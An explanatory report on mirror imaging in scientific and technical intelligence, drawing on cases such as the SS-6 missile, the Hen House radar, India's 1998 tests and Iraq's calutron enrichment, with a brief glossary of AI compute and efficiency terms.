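# Mirror imaging in assessing a rival's path to advanced technology

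## What mirror imaging is, and how a rival's technology is assessed

In June 1940 Britain's leading expert on radio waves opposed sending an aircraft to search for a German navigation beam, arguing that such a signal would have to bend around the earth to reach London. The aircraft went up on 21 June and found the beam. British engineers then built jammers that sent German bombs into open country for months.

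Clark tells the story in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, a mid-1970s article that the CIA has since declassified. The expert mistook the limits of British knowledge for the limits of German engineering. This is one kind of mirror imaging, which means assuming that a rival reasons, designs or chooses as the analyst's own side would. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of papers first written for CIA analysts, describes it as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. When analysts don't know what the other side will do, they assume it will do what the United States would do in its place.

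The assumption can concern a rival's motives, or whether it would do something given what it stands to gain and lose. It can also concern the technical route, meaning the method, design and sequence of steps by which a country or company reaches a capability. An analyst may accept that the rival wants a capability and still be wrong about how the rival will get it. The expert of 1940 could have been wrong about the beam even with a correct reading of German intentions. The same difficulty now arises with artificial intelligence, where governments try to judge a rival's progress from what they can see of its computers.

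### Misjudging motives: India in 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and American intelligence gave no warning. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that had just taken office, had campaigned on a promise to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal. Yet a CIA paper of 13 April barely mentioned the subject and suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent, according to *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006). The CIA's director asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. The government kept Jeremiah's report secret, but he presented the main findings at a news conference on 2 June, and the CIA (1998) released a transcript.

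Jeremiah's "bottom line" was that intelligence officers and policymakers had expected the BJP to "behave as we behave". They discounted the party's promise because Western parties often say one thing in their platforms and do another once they face the difficulties of office. They also could not see why a government would give up economic advantages by testing. Jeremiah said the BJP was "dead serious". It was also in a hurry, because its previous government had lasted only 13 days.

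Mirror imaging does not explain the whole failure. Indian officials hid the preparations well and said publicly that they would not test, and the CIA had only one analyst regularly assigned to the problem. When a reporter asked how much of this was an American failure and how much was an Indian success at keeping a secret, Jeremiah answered "about equal". Richelson adds that India had drawn back from a test in 1995 under American pressure, which may have persuaded analysts that it would do so again. That inference is not mirror imaging, because it is based on India's own record.

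Two of Jeremiah's remarks concern the second, technical form of mirror imaging, the error about a rival's route. He said that India's programme was home-grown, not derived from the American, Chinese, Russian or French ones, which made some of its characteristics hard to observe. He also said that American monitoring had worked to "the criteria that you would expect for our systems", which the Indians did not necessarily follow. The rest of this report deals with this second form.

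### Why the mind fills gaps with its own experience

Heuer explains that intelligence problems nearly always involve missing information, so analysts have to rely on beliefs about how things normally happen. These beliefs form a mind-set, which he regards as unavoidable and in itself neither good nor bad. He compares memory to a spider's web in which any point can connect to any other. Each time a person links the same two points, the connection becomes easier to follow, until following it is a habit and the ideas near it are the ones that come to mind. An engineer who has spent twenty years on American rockets therefore tends to think first of American methods.

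Once people have formed a picture of something, Heuer argues, they easily accept information that fits it and overlook, distort or explain away the rest. They are also poor at noticing that they do this. In one experiment he cites, stock market analysts predicted the prices of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighed each factor. A statistical model built from their predictions described their reasoning more accurately than their own explanations did. Experts in such studies believed they were balancing many considerations when a few largely determined their judgments. An analyst who believes they have looked at all the evidence may therefore still be basing the estimate on one unexamined assumption from their own country.

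The less analysts know about a rival, the more they have to fill in with their own assumptions. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials dismissed it because the country had no enemy against which a nuclear bomb would be useful, and Heuer notes that those who knew least about South Africa were especially inclined to do so. He accepts that when there is no way to learn how the other side thinks, asking what one would do oneself may be the only option, but he puts little confidence in the answer.

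Psychologists have measured the underlying tendency in people with no connection to intelligence work. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", with half the students assigned to each message. Students who refused still got their course credit. Each student privately ticked a box to accept or decline, then estimated what percentage of other students would do the same.

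Of the 80, 48 agreed and 32 refused. Those who agreed guessed, on average, that 62.2% of students would agree, while those who refused guessed that 33.0% would agree and 67.0% would refuse. The two groups faced the same request on the same campus, but their estimates differed by 29 percentage points, and each group thought most students would choose as it had.

The true share was 60%, so the students who agreed were nearly right, but they had no special insight. Exactly half of the students accepted the "Repent" board, and those who did guessed 63.5% by the same kind of reasoning. Projection gives good answers when other people happen to resemble the person guessing, which is a large part of why people keep using it. It is not foolish for someone who knows nothing else, since one's own choice is some evidence about what people do. But projection feels the same whether or not the resemblance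 holds.

The students in the same experiment also rated the character of one person who had supposedly agreed to wear the board and one who had refused. Those who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about the person who agreed, as if wearing the board revealed something odd, while those who had agreed saw little difference between the two. If engineers react similarly to foreign designs, they will tend to see an unfamiliar solution as a sign of backwardness or eccentricity when it may be a reasonable response to different circumstances.

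The effect also grows with ambiguity. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found larger effects on questions that left people the most room to interpret the options for themselves. This fits Heuer's account of gap-filling, and a blurred photograph of a foreign test range is also highly open to interpretation.

None of these students was guessing about a foreign weapons bureau, so the percentages do not carry over to that task. In a chapter of Fischhoff and Chauvin's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), the psychologist Barbara Spellman notes that nearly all such research used American participants, mostly undergraduates, and that people elsewhere reason differently in many respects. The research probably describes American analysts better than it describes the people they study. For mirror imaging, the analysts' reasoning is what matters, since they are the ones projecting.

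### Confirmation bias and stereotypes

People often use "mirror imaging" loosely to mean any stubborn mistake about a foreign country. Two other errors are similar enough to be confused with it, but they need different remedies.

Confirmation bias affects how people treat evidence once they have a hypothesis. Spellman describes two habits, searching only for information that fits the favoured idea and devaluing or explaining away information that does not. The second worries her more, because people looking for support will often find contrary evidence anyway. Mirror imaging concerns where the hypothesis came from, so either bias can occur without the other. An analyst can assume that a rival works the way the analyst's own country does and still test that assumption fairly. An analyst can also start from a well-founded idea about the rival and then dismiss any evidence against it.

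In practice the two often occur together. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay on analytic failure by Davis, a CIA analyst and teacher, which gives the example of the 1973 Yom Kippur War. CIA analysts assumed that shrewd leaders do not start wars they expect to lose, so they read the Egyptian and Syrian mobilisations as exercises or defensive moves. A supervisor later recalled that the team had decided not to give a warning until it saw a certain sign. When that sign came, the team waited for a second and then a third, by which time the war had begun. The analysts' assumption partly reflected what seemed sensible in Washington. They eventually learned that President Sadat of Egypt had believed he would lose power if he did not risk a war.

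A stereotype, unlike mirror imaging, is a fixed model of the rival drawn from the rival's own past, and experts are the most likely to hold one. Davis reports that veteran analysts resent being accused of mirror imaging, with some justification, because many of those who misjudged Khrushchev before the Cuban missile crisis had spent years studying how Soviet leaders behaved. He argues that even these analysts had gaps in their knowledge, which they filled with what would make sense to an American-trained rationalist.

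The dispute over the Soviet SS-8 missile shows how a stereotype can influence a technical judgment. According to Clark, when testing began in 1961, US Air Force analysts reasoned that the Soviets already had one large intercontinental missile and one small one, so the next would be larger still. They extrapolated from a Soviet pattern, not an American one. CIA analysts disagreed, and neither side gave way until 1964, when the missile appeared in a Moscow parade and proved to be small.

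Knowing more about a rival can make a stereotype worse, even though it is the obvious cure for mirror imaging. One senior analyst told Davis that in 1989 there was a nearly perfect correlation between how much expertise colleagues had and how long they took to see that Eastern Europe's governments were losing control. Studying the other side harder therefore helps only people who have not already decided what it is like.

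### How analysts make a technical estimate

Scientific and technical intelligence is the assessment of foreign research, weapons and technology from secret and open sources. According to Clark, it began in 1939, when the British assigned the physicist R. V. Jones to the Air Staff's intelligence branch. Jones worked out the probable frequency of a German radio beam before aircraft took off to search for it.

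The main purpose is to identify a new weapon and describe its characteristics, which can indicate its intended targets. Clark gives the example of missile accuracy. If a Soviet warhead could land within about a quarter of a nautical mile of its target, the missile was almost certainly meant for American missile silos. If it could get no closer than half a mile, its likely targets were cities and industry. A weapon's characteristics also determine how to counter it. The United States knew a great deal about the SA-2, the anti-aircraft missile that defended North Vietnam, and on some raids its countermeasures made the system almost useless. It knew very little about the newer SA-6, and Israel lost large numbers of aircraft to Egyptian missile defences in 1973.

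Clark lists six sources from which an analyst builds such a description:

- photographs
- intercepted signals
- human sources
- foreign scientific and technical literature
- the results of US work
- basic physical laws

Many analysts call the first two "hard" intelligence and the next two "soft". Clark thinks this is unfortunate, because human sources and published papers have supplied some of the most valuable insights. The last two do not usually count as intelligence, but Clark includes them because they show what engineers have done and what anyone could do. He says they take as much of an analyst's time as the others.

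Analysts compare these sources to produce an estimate. Photographs and signals provide signatures, the observable traces of an activity, such as a building's shape or a radio emission. Physical laws rule out some explanations. Experience at home suggests what kind of machine would leave such traces, and foreign literature and human sources help to show whether the rival's engineers would build it that way. Clark's guiding rule for choosing among the remaining explanations is Occam's razor, which favors the one that accounts for the observations with the fewest hypotheses.

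In one of Clark's cases, CIA analysts were studying a Soviet missile-defence radar. The experts they consulted concluded from incomplete information that it was two radars, because a large flat structure stood beside the main antenna. After more analysis and a close look at Soviet antenna technology, most intelligence analysts decided that the structure was a feed, the part that passes radio energy to or from the main antenna. The experts would not accept this, so the CIA had to keep searching for a signal from the second radar. The Soviets then built an operational version that replaced the flat structure with something nobody could mistake for a radar. Clark does not attribute the experts' mistake to American practice in particular, but knowledge of how Soviet designers built antennas helped correct it.

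Mirror imaging comes from the fifth source, home experience, but that source is still legitimate. Without it, an analyst would often have no idea what a strange shape in a photograph might be. But a successful American programme proves that a technology is possible, not that there is only one way to build it. A failed programme proves even less, only that one group's attempt did not succeed.

Physical laws are a safer basis for assessment because they apply equally to both sides, but people can misapply them. The British expert who declared the beam impossible in 1940 was appealing to physics. Occam's razor does not settle the matter either, because a familiar design nearly always looks simpler to the people who know it. Clark's safeguard is for analysts to spend years developing a feel for foreign research groups, including their preferred approaches and the resources that constrain them.

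### Four cases, and the error each invites

Clark sorts the problems of technical intelligence into four cases, according to whether the analyst's own side has developed the weapon and whether the rival has. He credits Jones with the first three and adds the fourth himself.

| | They develop it | They do not develop it |
|---|---|---|
| **We develop it** | Case 1, the most common. The error is to assume that their version works like ours. | Case 2. The error is to credit them with a copy of our programme, which no lack of evidence can disprove. |
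| **We do not develop it** | Case 3, the most dangerous. The error is to dismiss their programme because we failed at it or never tried. | Case 4, the most frustrating. The error is to chase an imagined system that neither side has built. |

Case 1 is harder than it looks. The analyst can ask the engineers who built the home country's version, but those engineers are also the people most attached to their own solutions. American missile experts who insisted on American design approaches delayed an accurate assessment of the Soviet SS-6 rocket for years.

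Case 2 shows that mirror imaging can lead analysts to overestimate a rival as well as underestimate one. They may assume that if the United States has built a certain kind of radar, the Soviet Union must be building one too. Clark remembers Air Force estimates that made such predictions year after year.

In Case 3 the sceptics are often scientists who tried a similar approach, failed, and then felt obliged to discourage everyone else. In the early 1960s, parts of the intelligence community warned that Soviet antiship missiles threatened the American surface fleet. Few took the threat seriously until one of these missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967. Clark writes that many defence officials then went to the other extreme and began calling American warships sitting ducks.

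In Case 4 there is no home programme to check proposals against, so people can propose almost anything, even a laser defence in orbit that would have cost more than the Apollo programme. Clark observes that such ideas usually come from outside the intelligence agencies and never quite go away. This case lends itself to overcorrection, which means crediting a rival with an unfamiliar route on too little evidence in order to avoid mirror imaging.

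The table has a limitation when the question is how a rival will build a weapon, because it sorts by weapon and two countries can build the same weapon by different methods. A rival that reaches a familiar capability by a method the home side abandoned belongs in Case 1 by capability and Case 3 by method. An analyst who files the problem under Case 1 will feel confident and will consult the experts least likely to expect the unfamiliar method.

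### The terms needed for AI

American and Chinese companies both build advanced AI models, so AI belongs in Case 1 when judged by capability. Whether it also belongs there when judged by method depends on a few quantities and techniques.

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training, in which computers process large amounts of data and gradually adjust the weights. Compute is the computing power that training takes, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Scaling means improving models by training them with more compute, data and parameters. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

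Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new training method reaches the same test score with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, and a developer with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000 in the same time.

Developers can also build on work that someone else has paid for in two other ways. One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The other is to use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without paying for the original training.

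Chips are much easier to observe than training methods. They pass through customs and fill large buildings that use a lot of electricity, leaving the kinds of signs that intelligence agencies have long known how to read. A better training method may be only a few pages of code, and there may be no outward sign of it until the finished model appears. To judge what a rival can do with its chips, an analyst who has counted them must still estimate how much capability each one yields, and the most readily available figure is from the analyst's own country.

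## Filling gaps in the data with one's own designs

American analysts studied the SS-6, the first Soviet intercontinental missile, for about ten years before they could look at one. They had data from many flights, because the Soviets also used the rocket to launch spacecraft, and American stations tracked it by radar and recorded its radio signals. When the Soviet Union exhibited an SS-6 at the Paris Air Show in 1967, the analysts saw that they had been wrong about its fuel, its engines and the shape of its tanks.

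In *The Case of the SS-6*, written for the CIA's in-house journal, Wonus (1969) reviewed the old estimates to find out why they had been wrong. Wonus concluded that the data had been good enough and that analysts had mostly read the signals correctly. They usually went wrong when they tried to relate Soviet technology directly to American technology.

### Reading a rocket from its radio signals

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements to the ground, known as telemetry, such as its acceleration, the pressures in its engines and the level of liquid in its tanks. Soviet engineers had a key that showed which measurement each channel carried, and in what units. American analysts had only unlabelled traces, which usually began some time after launch, when the missile rose above the listening station's horizon.

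Brandwein, in *Telemetry Analysis*, explained in the fall of 1964 how they managed without the key. They started with acceleration. A rocket with steady thrust accelerates harder as it burns off its own weight, and the trace has to follow the equation

a × (K₁ − t) = K₂

where a is the acceleration and t is the time since the stage began burning. K₁ is the stage's starting weight divided by the rate at which it burns propellant. K₂ is the specific impulse, meaning the thrust an engine gets for each unit of propellant it burns per second. Once analysts had found the acceleration trace, they looked for another with the same small irregularities, which was probably the pressure in the engine. They worked through the other channels in a similar way.

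K₁ and K₂ are both ratios, so the analyst cannot get a weight or a thrust from them without knowing how much propellant the rocket burns each second, which depends on the size of the tanks. Knowing the proportions in which the rocket burns its propellants also helps to identify them.

### The assumption about the tanks

The SS-6 had a central stage, called the sustainer, with four boosters around it. The sustainer had one tank for fuel and another for the oxidizer, which supplies the oxygen to burn the fuel. Both tanks had level sensors, and analysts could see how fast each level was falling.

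They wanted to know the volumes. The volume that leaves a cylindrical tank each second is the speed at which the level falls, v, multiplied by the tank's cross-section, which depends on the square of its diameter, d. So the ratio of oxidizer to fuel is

(v of oxidizer ÷ v of fuel) × (d of oxidizer tank ÷ d of fuel tank)²

The sensors supplied the first bracket but not the second. Analysts took American rockets as their standard and assumed that the two tanks had the same diameter. This made the second bracket equal to one and gave a ratio of about 1:1.

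In Paris they saw that the lower tank, which held the fuel, was clearly narrower than the upper one. Wonus gives the true ratio as about 1.60:1. Suppose the two levels fell at the same speed. The squared term would then equal 1.6, so the diameters would differ by a factor of √1.6, or about 1.26. A difference of roughly a quarter in width, which is hard to notice in a trace on paper, changes the ratio by 60%.

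This factor is only an average, because the real oxidizer tank consisted of two conical sections joined together, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Second stage of the Soyuz rocket*. If the fuel tank was 2.15 metres across, a factor of 1.26 would make the oxidizer tank about 2.7 metres across on average. That is plausible, since the Federation of American Scientists lists the sustainer's diameter as 2.15 metres at its narrowest and 2.95 at its widest.

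The ratio mattered because different fuels need different amounts of oxygen. *Liquid Fuels* (Dunn, 1997) gives the densities and best mixtures needed to work out the volumes. For UDMH, one of the nitrogen-based fuels called amines, the best mixture is about 1.1 volumes of liquid oxygen to one of fuel. For kerosene, it is about 1.8 to one. The specific impulses of the two combinations differ by only about 3% in Dunn's table, so the volume ratio is a much better clue to which fuel a rocket uses. A reading of 1:1 suggested an amine, which is what the American analysts chose.

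The SS-6 burned kerosene. The later Soyuz rocket kept the SS-6's sustainer stage mostly unchanged, and that stage carries 63.8 tons of oxygen and 26.3 tons of kerosene. At Dunn's densities, the ratio of oxygen to kerosene is about 1.7:1 by volume, close to Wonus's corrected figure.

In 1964, three years before the Paris show, Brandwein mentioned the assumption about the tanks in passing in his general account of the method and called it "reasonable". The same article described a way to test it. The level sensors picked up sloshing in a tank as a slow ripple. When the liquid is deep, how fast it sloshes depends only on the missile's acceleration and the tank's diameter. Two tanks in the same stage have the same acceleration, so if one is 1.26 times as wide as the other, the liquid in the narrower one should slosh about 12% faster. Sloshing showed up only occasionally, and Wonus does not mention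 anyone using it to check the SS-6's tanks.

The Soviets' announcements were consistent with kerosene, and many intelligence officers had correctly identified the propellants. Wonus writes that colleagues guided by the "divine righteousness of domestic design concepts" overruled these officers.

### How the error spread to the engines and the weight

Analysts knew the sustainer's specific impulse well. They had intercepted telemetry from an SS-6 while it was still on the launch pad, where an accelerometer reads exactly one g, so they could calibrate the rest of the trace from that reading. They also had plenty of acceleration data for the boosters but had not worked out how to calculate the boosters' specific impulse from it. So they took the sustainer's figure and scaled it down, as an American designer would have done.

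In American rockets of this type, the booster and sustainer engines had differently proportioned nozzles. A nozzle that widens more towards its exit produces more thrust in thin air, which suits an engine that keeps running at high altitude. The Soviets had instead adapted one engine for both jobs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the boosters reached a specific impulse of 305 to 308 seconds in a vacuum and the sustainer 305 to 316, so the figure needed little scaling.

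This mistake was worse than the one about the tanks. Analysts had to assume a tank diameter because the level sensors didn't show it. But the intercepted signals did indicate that both stages had the same engine, and analysts set that evidence aside because it conflicted with how Americans built rockets.

Analysts then used the low figure for specific impulse to calculate the rocket's weight and thrust. They also estimated the weight of the empty structure from American methods of building and handling rockets, but the SS-6 turned out to be much more rigid than they had supposed. The CIA's *Soviet Technical Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1961), an estimate to which all the main US intelligence agencies contributed, roughly shows the result.

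| | US estimate, April 1961 | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff weight | 450,000–500,000 lb | about 617,000 lb |
| Takeoff thrust | about 750,000 lb | about 890,000–905,000 lb |
| Main engines | five | five, each with four combustion chambers |

The estimated weight was about a fifth to a quarter too low and the thrust about a sixth too low. Wonus attributes such errors mainly to American analogies, but does not work out how much each analogy contributed.

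The agencies were aware of the danger in general. In the State Department's 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they admitted relying considerably on analogies with American missiles to judge the Soviet missile's accuracy. A year later they wrote that the missile differed from American ones in important respects, and that they were trying to use fewer analogies when judging its accuracy and reliability. Despite this awareness, they made a wrong assumption in a routine calculation of tank volume.

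Analysts also argued for years about the layout of the SS-6. The Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, dropped two of its engines in flight but kept its tanks, while the SS-6 dropped four whole boosters, each with its own engine and tanks. In 1960 the agencies thought an Atlas-type design "somewhat more likely", and in 1961 they still could not say whether the tanks fell away with the engines. Wonus calls this one of the major intelligence controversies of the decade and says those who got it wrong had trusted "domestic logic" over the telemetry. Analysts also assumed the boosters' tanks would be cylinders, but the boosters were tapered cones.

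The most surprising discovery in Paris was that each main engine had several combustion chambers. The analysts had a better excuse for missing this. Soviet engineers usually fitted instruments to monitor the separate chambers only on the first few flights of a new missile, and the Americans had not intercepted telemetry from the powered part of those flights. Wonus still thinks the analysts should have worked it out, because the engine performed too well for a conventional design of 1957 and the SS-4, a Soviet missile of shorter range, also had an engine with several chambers.

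Wonus adds that analysts were reluctant to believe this even of the SS-4. They had accepted it by April 1961, when their estimate described the SS-4 as having four chambers working as a single unit and mentioned evidence that the Soviets were developing such an engine in 1955. The analysts therefore had a Soviet precedent in their own report, but a few pages later they described the intercontinental missile as having five main engines without suggesting that these might be built the same way.

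### Why the payload estimate was right

Analysts correctly estimated how much weight the SS-6 could carry, which Wonus considers the most important figure. They also identified the oxidizer as liquid oxygen, counted four engines in the first stage and one in the sustainer, and worked out the plumbing and tank positions.

They got the payload right because they had correctly measured the sustainer's energy and performance. They were wrong about which fuel it burned, but the calibrated accelerometer showed how much thrust the engine produced.

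Brandwein's 1964 article shows how much analysts can learn from acceleration alone, without guessing the shape of a tank. In his example, a second stage burns for 145 seconds and shuts down 250 seconds after launch. If it could keep burning until it had no weight left, its acceleration would become infinite 308 seconds after launch, or 58 seconds after shutdown. Since the stage loses weight at a steady rate, everything left at shutdown must weigh 58/145, or 40%, as much as the propellant it burned. That remaining weight includes the payload.

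Analysts of the SS-6 did best where measurements and physical laws led directly to the answer, and worst where they had to add a design choice of their own. The case therefore does not show that telemetry is useless without knowledge of the foreign design. Wonus wrote after the rocket had gone on display, which made it easier to say which assumptions analysts should have doubted. Wonus's claim that the mistakes came almost entirely from poor judgment also fits poorly with the fact that telemetry from the early flights was missing.

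### The Hen House radar

In 1960 American U-2 spy planes photographed very large radars at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test range for missile defence. The largest, which the Americans nicknamed Hen House, looked like the main radar of a missile defence system. American engineers were designing decoys and other devices to help warheads get past such a system, and they needed to know the radar's frequency.

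Photographs of the Soviet Hen House radar did not show its operating frequency, so analysts estimated it from American designs. Brandwein describes this in *Interaction in Weapons R&D*, an article based on a talk he gave in September 1966. Because American developers were building radars for similar purposes at 1,000 to 2,000 megahertz (MHz), the consensus was that Hen House would operate at about 1,000 MHz. The agencies working on decoys received this figure.

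The radar's true frequency was between 154 and 162 MHz, according to Gray's *Crystal Balls and Glass Bottles*. Its waves were therefore almost two metres long, when the Americans expected about 30 centimetres. Chaff, the cloud of metal strips that an attacker releases to confuse a radar, works best when each strip is about half a wavelength long. An attacker would therefore have needed strips nearly a metre long, rather than the roughly 15 centimetres implied by the American assumption.

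Evidence of the true frequency came early, by luck. On 28 October 1962 the Soviets exploded a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, and the electrically charged cloud reflected radar signals that would otherwise have passed into space. Stevens (1968), in *'Foretesting' ABM Systems*, says listening stations in the Middle East picked up the reflected signals. These included new signals in the very high frequency (VHF) band, far below 1,000 MHz, from a powerful radar near Sary Shagan.

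For a long time few analysts took an interest. Brandwein suggests that too many had already made up their minds about the frequency. American nuclear tests had also shown that a high-altitude explosion can black out radio waves at lower frequencies, so a missile-defence radar using them seemed pointless because it would fail after the first nuclear explosion. But the Americans had done their tests in the tropics, while the Soviets were likely to put their radars in the Arctic, where the blackout would be much less severe.

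More evidence came from Soviet industry. Gray reports that a German engineer who returned from Leningrad in 1952 described a costly project there to build an unusually powerful tube for VHF radars. A Soviet catalogue listed a matching tube in 1954, and in 1959 the Soviets introduced an air-defence radar that operated within the tube's published limits. They then developed two stronger tubes of the same family. By early 1963 intelligence officers could predict large fixed radars operating at 150 to 200 MHz, but American experts told them that no such radar would work below 500 MHz.

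Gray attributes this to the different skills the two countries had learned. The United States had concentrated on shorter wavelengths during the Second World War, and its engineers thought VHF radars gave too little detail. Most Soviet wartime radars had used VHF, which also offered longer range and less interference from unwanted echoes. Gray chose cases in which the method worked, and he concedes that its success rate in predicting particular systems is bound to be low. But the method started from what Soviet factories were making, and it gave the right frequency band while the consensus was still wrong.

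Further analysis showed that the signals of 1962 could only have come from a radar with the dimensions and orientation of Hen House. By late 1964 most of the analytical groups had the right answer, but one group's opposition kept the agencies from passing a firm finding to the engineers. The laboratories did not receive the finding in an effective form for another two years, about four years after the signals arrived. Brandwein would not guess how many millions of dollars a quicker answer would have saved.

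A wrong figure can also make it harder to collect the evidence that would correct it, because a listener has to know where to tune the receiver. The US Navy tried to pick up Hen House's signals reflected off the moon. According to Eliot's *Moon Bounce Elint*, it could not find them until other sources supplied specific information about the frequency, and it succeeded in January 1964. Eliot does not say which frequencies the Navy had tried before that.

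### Two ways to guide a missile

Brandwein's 1966 talk also described a case in which the unfamiliar design was good. The United States and the Soviet Union both began work on guidance for intercontinental missiles in about 1955 and solved the problem in very different ways.

The Americans used a simple engine with fixed thrust and a complicated guidance system. An onboard digital computer continuously calculated when to shut down the engine so that the warhead would land near its target. The Soviets worked out the trajectory before launch. Their engine was somewhat more elaborate because it could vary its thrust to keep the missile on the planned path, but their guidance system was much simpler and did almost no calculation in flight.

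Brandwein said that "both systems work fine." He thought American designers would have found the Soviet one very appealing if they had considered it in time, because it was simple and quickly became reliable. But American agencies did not collect useful flight data on it until 1959, did not understand it until 1963, and did not begin to share the results outside the intelligence community until 1965, long after the American design was finished.

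In 1961 the agencies recognised that Soviet guidance differed from American techniques, and they estimated that half the warheads would land within about two nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) of the target. Russian sources cited by the Federation of American Scientists give 2.5 to 5 kilometres. An analyst who assumed that an accurate missile needs an onboard computer, and found no sign of one, could have wrongly concluded that Soviet missiles were inaccurate.

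The same habit affected engineers who were not assessing foreign missiles. Soviet designers had found a way to keep a missile stable without the fragile, expensive instruments that every American missile used. An American analyst who had worked this out got the idea into a proposal for a new NASA launch vehicle. NASA's staff did not know that the Soviets had been testing the method for years, and NASA rejected it on the grounds that nobody had enough test experience with it.

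### How a guess comes to count as evidence

Analysts made the same mistake with the SS-6's fuel and Hen House's frequency. In each case, they made a sound observation, filled a gap in it by assuming the rival had made their own country's design choice, and got a wrong number. They then used that number as if they had measured it.

One problem is that an estimate completed this way looks as reliable as the data that went into it. An engineer who reads that a radar operates at about 1,000 MHz cannot tell that the radar's size came from the photograph and the frequency from American practice. Evidence of a different frequency then appears to conflict with an established fact. Later estimates that use the number also tend to agree with one another, and analysts can mistake this agreement for confirmation. Brandwein warned in 1964 that in telemetry analysis one wrong conclusion "will propagate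 errors".

Stevens describes a similar problem in judging whole weapon systems. Answering the most important questions, such as what a weapon is for and how well it works, takes a long chain of deductions, and the evidence for several steps is missing. Analysts fill these gaps by assuming that the foreign designer is rational, which in practice means "rational to us". Stevens was criticising a colleague, Ed Tauss, who had designed an imaginary Soviet missile-defence system around Hen House, shown mathematically that it would work, and taken it as a guide to what the Soviets were building. Most of the description turned out to be wrong, and Stevens asked whether other wrong designs would have passed the same test.

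Stevens still thought relying on reason was justified on the whole. Home experience helped in the dispute over the SS-8's size, where a comparison based largely on American engines gave the right answer. Brandwein reports in *The SS-8 Controversy* that contractors had compared how long different engines took to lose pressure after shutdown. A small American engine with 16,000 pounds of thrust took 0.09 seconds, and an Apollo booster engine with 1.5 million pounds took 0.54. The SS-8's second-stage engine took 0.16 to 0.18 seconds, which suggested a thrust of 45,000 to 100,000 pounds, far too little for the giant missile the Air Force expected.

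The Air Force's side objected that no physical law connects the two quantities, and showed that an Atlas engine with a different valve could shut down much faster. They were right about the physics, but the missile did turn out to be small. The contractors' comparison was better supported than the assumption about the SS-6's tanks because it included Soviet engines whose thrust analysts already knew, and these fell on the same curve as the American ones. Several other clues also pointed to a small missile.

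## Ruling out a route that one's own side rejected

In 1939 British scientists wanted a material that could detect infrared radiation at wavelengths beyond two microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Military laboratories had tried every likely substance, including lead sulphide, over eighteen years and had found nothing that worked beyond about 1.8 microns. In 1944 British intelligence proved that the Germans had lead sulphide cells that worked up to 3.5 microns.

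Jones, in *The Scientific Intelligencer*, uses this example to explain an error unlike the ones analysts made about the SS-6 and Hen House. Those analysts filled a gap in their knowledge by assuming a design from their own country, whereas the British laboratories had ruled out a possibility because they had tried it and failed. This is Clark's third case, and one of the three he took from Jones.

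Jones thought that success in physics had encouraged the habit. Physicists made great advances by accepting that certain things cannot be done, such as sending a signal faster than light. Jones called these rules "principles of impotence". A scientist whose experiment has failed is tempted to blame another such rule, and can usually invent one with a little ingenuity. The Germans did this too. Before 1939 many engineers believed that radio valves could not generate waves a few centimetres long, because electrons took too long to cross the valve. British engineers found a way, but the Germans went on believing it was impossible until they recovered a radar set from a British aircraft.

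A failed attempt by competent people is still some evidence that a rival would fail too, but how much depends on why they stopped. If a law of nature stopped them, it will stop a rival as well. If they lacked a technique, the rival may have it. If they stopped because they had found something cheaper, the method works, and a rival who cannot get the cheaper alternative may have good reason to use it. People tend to remember that a method was judged to be no good long after they have forgotten the reason.

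### How a calutron separates uranium

Iraq's nuclear programme of the 1980s used a method that the United States had dropped because it found a cheaper one.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. About 0.7% is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to around 90% for a weapon. The two isotopes behave almost the same way in chemical reactions, so engineers usually have to rely on the difference in mass, which is just over 1%, to separate them.

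A calutron uses a magnet to separate uranium isotopes. Operators heat a uranium compound into a vapour, give its atoms an electric charge, and fire them in a beam into a vacuum tank between the poles of a large electromagnet. The magnetic field bends the beam into a curve. Uranium-238 atoms are heavier than uranium-235 atoms, so they follow a slightly wider curve. After half a circle, the two isotopes arrive at slightly different places, where separate graphite pockets catch them.

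Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008), in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, give the distance between the two beams when they arrive:

distance = R × (m ÷ M)

The distance between the two beams is R × m/M, where R is the radius of the curve, m is the difference in mass between the isotopes and M is their average mass. For a radius of one metre, this is 100 × 3/238, or 1.26 centimetres. The beams also blur by R × α², where α is the widest angle (in radians) at which atoms leave the source. The beams overlap unless α² is smaller than 3/238, so α has to stay below about 6.4 degrees. A stronger beam is harder to keep that narrow, so operators have to trade purity against output.

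A calutron's output is low because it handles uranium one atom at a time. A one-ampere beam running continuously for a year would carry only about half a kilogram of uranium-235, and a production calutron produces a beam of roughly a tenth of an ampere. Erkman and colleagues estimate that 50 kilograms a year would take at least 1,000 calutrons. The product would be only 10 to 20% pure, so about 300 more would have to enrich it again. Calutrons also work in batches, so operators must repeatedly stop them to remove the product and clean out the uranium that missed the collector pockets.

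### Why the United States gave it up

During the Second World War the United States built 1,152 calutrons at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In the first half of 1945 they produced about six kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a month, and they supplied the material for the Hiroshima bomb. By the middle of that year a second method, gaseous diffusion, had proved cheaper. It pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Soon after the war the government began shutting the calutrons down. It kept two of the nine buildings, and their machines went on to make small amounts of isotopes for research, industry, medicine and military use.

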